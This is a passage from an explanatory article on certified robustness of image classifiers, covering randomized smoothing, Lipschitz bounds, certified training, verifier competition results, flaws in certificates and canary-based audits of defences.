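$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, which can reduce the top label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ at worst. It can raise the runner-up's to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$ at most, and the two meet at $r = R$.

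Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them:

1. Classify a few noisy copies to guess the top label.
2. Classify many new ones, often 100,000, and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a value of $p_A$ that is below the true probability with, say, 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above 1/2, set $p_B = 1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise, give no certificate.

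With $\sigma = 0.25$, a $p_A$ of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and a $p_A$ of 0.99 gives 0.58. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, $p_A$ is only about 0.99993 and the radius is about 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

The guarantee from randomized smoothing is probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence per image, a test set with 10,000 certificates could contain about ten that are wrong because of sampling error. The method also suits the $L_2$ norm much better than $L_\infty$. Covering every $L_\infty$ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image would require an $L_2$ radius of 1.74.

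Two recent papers address the method's practical problems. A common approach is to remove the noise with a diffusion model before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to cope with the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear version of the network and certifies images nearly ten times faster. Such a certificate is valid only if the calculation allows for the error of the linear approximation.

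### Lipschitz bounds

Another way to certify $L_2$ robustness is to limit how fast the network's output can change. If a difference between two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, it changes by at most $K$ times the length of the perturbation. A difference of 0.3 with $K = 1$ therefore keeps its sign under any perturbation shorter than 0.3. This calculation is deterministic and takes one run of the network.

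Getting a small $K$ is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each would give 1,024 and reduce the certified radius from 0.3 to 0.0003. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks mainly from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths exactly, and shifts that move values sideways. Every layer then has a constant of 1, and they trained networks with up to two billion parameters.

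### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Adversarially trained networks do well under attack, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them in a reasonable time. Developers who want certificates therefore use certified training, which makes the network easier to verify. A common form mixes the loss on an adversarial example with a worst-case loss from interval bounds:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

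The first term is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the second is an upper bound. Training on interval bounds alone produces networks that are easy to verify but less accurate. Tighter bounds usually give worse results in training, apparently because they make the loss less smooth.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network adversarially, then train a second network to imitate it while keeping the interval loss low. Unlike defensive distillation, this approach does not depend on attacks failing, because a verifier checks the second network afterwards.

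### The gap between proofs and attacks

The table gives results for $L_\infty$ changes. The CIFAR-10 networks come from Melis and colleagues, and the ImageNet network comes from De Palma, who reduced the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Network and budget | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, adversarial training | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, certified training | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
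| CIFAR-10, 8/255, adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, certified training | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255, certified training | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

For the certified CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the two bounds are only 0.85 points apart, so its true robust accuracy on this test set is known almost exactly. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it because its robust accuracy at the same budget could be almost anywhere from 0% to 42%.

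The zeros are rough estimates because Melis and colleagues tried to verify only the first ten images for each adversarially trained network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ten failures in a row would not be surprising even if the verifier could prove a fifth of all images robust. De Palma checked 500 images for similar networks and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255, which supports the low figures for CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the certified share was 17.4%.

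Certified training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.5 percentage points at the smaller perturbation budget and 19.9 at the larger one. On the reduced ImageNet photographs, De Palma's adversarially trained teacher had 40.30% clean accuracy, while the certified network trained from it had 28.17%.

The gap is much wider between the best networks of each kind. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, RobustBench's leading model has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% clean accuracy. The highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.39%, for a network with a Lipschitz bound and 54.84% clean accuracy. The 33-point difference reflects both what verifiers cannot prove and what developers give up to make a network provable, so it does not mean that attacks overestimate the leading model's robustness by that much.

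For $L_2$ changes, Hu and colleagues certified 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 108/255, or 0.42, with 92.7% clean accuracy. The leading RobustBench model has 84.97% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so the gap at 0.5 is at least 29 points. On ImageNet, they certified 41.2% of images at 36/255 with 57.0% clean accuracy, and 22.4% at a budget of 1 using a second network with 41.0% clean accuracy. They give no accuracies under attack. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, an $L_2$ budget of 1 includes all $L_\infty$ changes only up to about 0.66/255, a sixth of the usual ImageNet budget.

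### How large a network verifiers can handle

The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. Its verification problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers because larger ones are too hard to verify, and their perturbation limit was only 1/255.

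How a network was trained can matter more than its size. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of six seven-layer networks, all products of certified training. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases. Two of the networks, for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, differ only in width:

| Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
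| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column adds the unsettled images to the certified ones, on the assumption that the verifier found a counterexample for every other correctly classified image. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may be the more robust of the two. Running its 1,433 unsettled cases one after another would take almost 17 days of computing. A verifier that runs out of time can reverse the ranking of two defences, as a weak attack can.

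### Errors in certificates

No attack can overturn a valid proof, but a verifier's proof may be invalid because it rests on an assumption that an attacker can violate. For example, one early system scaled to ImageNet networks by assuming that only some units mattered for each image. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that an adversarial example could work through the units the system ignored.

Rounding can also break a certificate. Many proofs assume the network calculates with exact real numbers, but the actual network uses floating-point arithmetic. Jung and Szyller cite work by Jia and Rinard showing that an attacker can exploit this difference to find errors inside a certified region. This matters most for images whose smallest margin is close to zero.

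Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the permitted range by a small tolerance. One verifier could then prove an image robust while another produced a "counterexample" just outside the range, and the organisers could count both answers as correct. Since 2026, counterexamples have had to fall within the range, with no tolerance.

Ordinary bugs in verification tools are a further risk. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. One early prototype gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of the code from their instructions.

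These counts probably miss some false proofs, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks avoid this problem. One contains counterexamples that its designers planted where PGD is unlikely to find them, and the other consists of logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

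### What neither bound covers

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both measure how a classifier behaves near particular test images. Goodfellow and Papernot noted that nobody can list every image near which a classifier should keep its answer constant. A user can run a verifier on each new image, but without the correct label, a certificate shows only that small changes will not alter the model's answer, which may be wrong.

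Both bounds also hold only for the chosen norm, so an $L_\infty$ proof does not cover an attacker who repaints a few pixels. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, stressed that every certified defence of the time had this limitation. He called robustness within a norm a "toy game" for basic research that does not represent real attacks, but considered it useful because it is precise and, though simple, defenders had found it extremely hard to win.

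An average over test images can also understate the risk. It measures how often the model fails if images arrive independently, but an attacker can search for one failure and send it repeatedly. Goodfellow calls this a test set attack. Suppose a verifier has certified 99% of 10,000 images, and the other 100 have adversarial examples. An attacker who finds one of those adversarial examples succeeds on every attempt, rather than on 1% of attempts. If the model already misclassifies an image, the attacker may not need to alter it.

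Goodfellow therefore suggested that, among models with the same error rate, a defender should prefer one whose mistakes are harder to find or less valuable to an attacker. He also suggested models whose answers vary randomly, so that they do not always repeat a mistake on the same input. This slows an attacker but may not stop one. If such a model gets an image wrong a tenth of the time, an attacker who can keep trying needs ten attempts on average.

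### Audits with planted training examples

In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed a way to look for a defence's weakest cases directly. They adapted it from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data. Their audit has four steps:

1. Train a reference model and use it to choose training images that a small change is likely to push into another class.
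2. Replace the correct label of each chosen image with the reference model's most likely wrong class, leaving the image itself unchanged.
3. Train the defended model on the modified data and keep the canaries for which it has learned the false label.
4. Attack each of these to see whether a change within the budget brings back the correct label.

For each image, they estimate the smallest margin that a perturbation within the budget can produce as $m(x)-\varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$, using the same linear extrapolation as FGSM. They then choose the images with the lowest estimates.

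In one audit, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were canaries with false labels, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. With adversarial training, the model learned 67.40% of the false labels, and a 20-step PGD attack reversed 91.10% of those. At a budget of 4/255, more than 60% of the learned canaries were still reversed. An ordinary attack on the same model succeeded on only 36.82% of the test images that the model had classified correctly. Three defences had similar accuracy under attack in the usual test, between 49.79% and 52.72%, but the share of canaries reversed ranged from 64.29% to 91.10%.

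The comparison with ordinary attacks probably exaggerates the danger. A canary is a mislabelled image among many similar, correctly labelled ones, so the model is likely to give the false label only in a small region around it. The attack pushes the image back to its correct class, which should be easier than causing a new error. A high attack success rate may therefore reflect how the model memorises wrong labels more than how vulnerable its weakest ordinary images are.

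Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With a defence based on interval and linear bounds, the averages were 0.0459 and 0.0090, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero. No attack succeeded within a certified radius, so they found no false certificates, and the smaller radii correctly reflected the canaries' much weaker protection.
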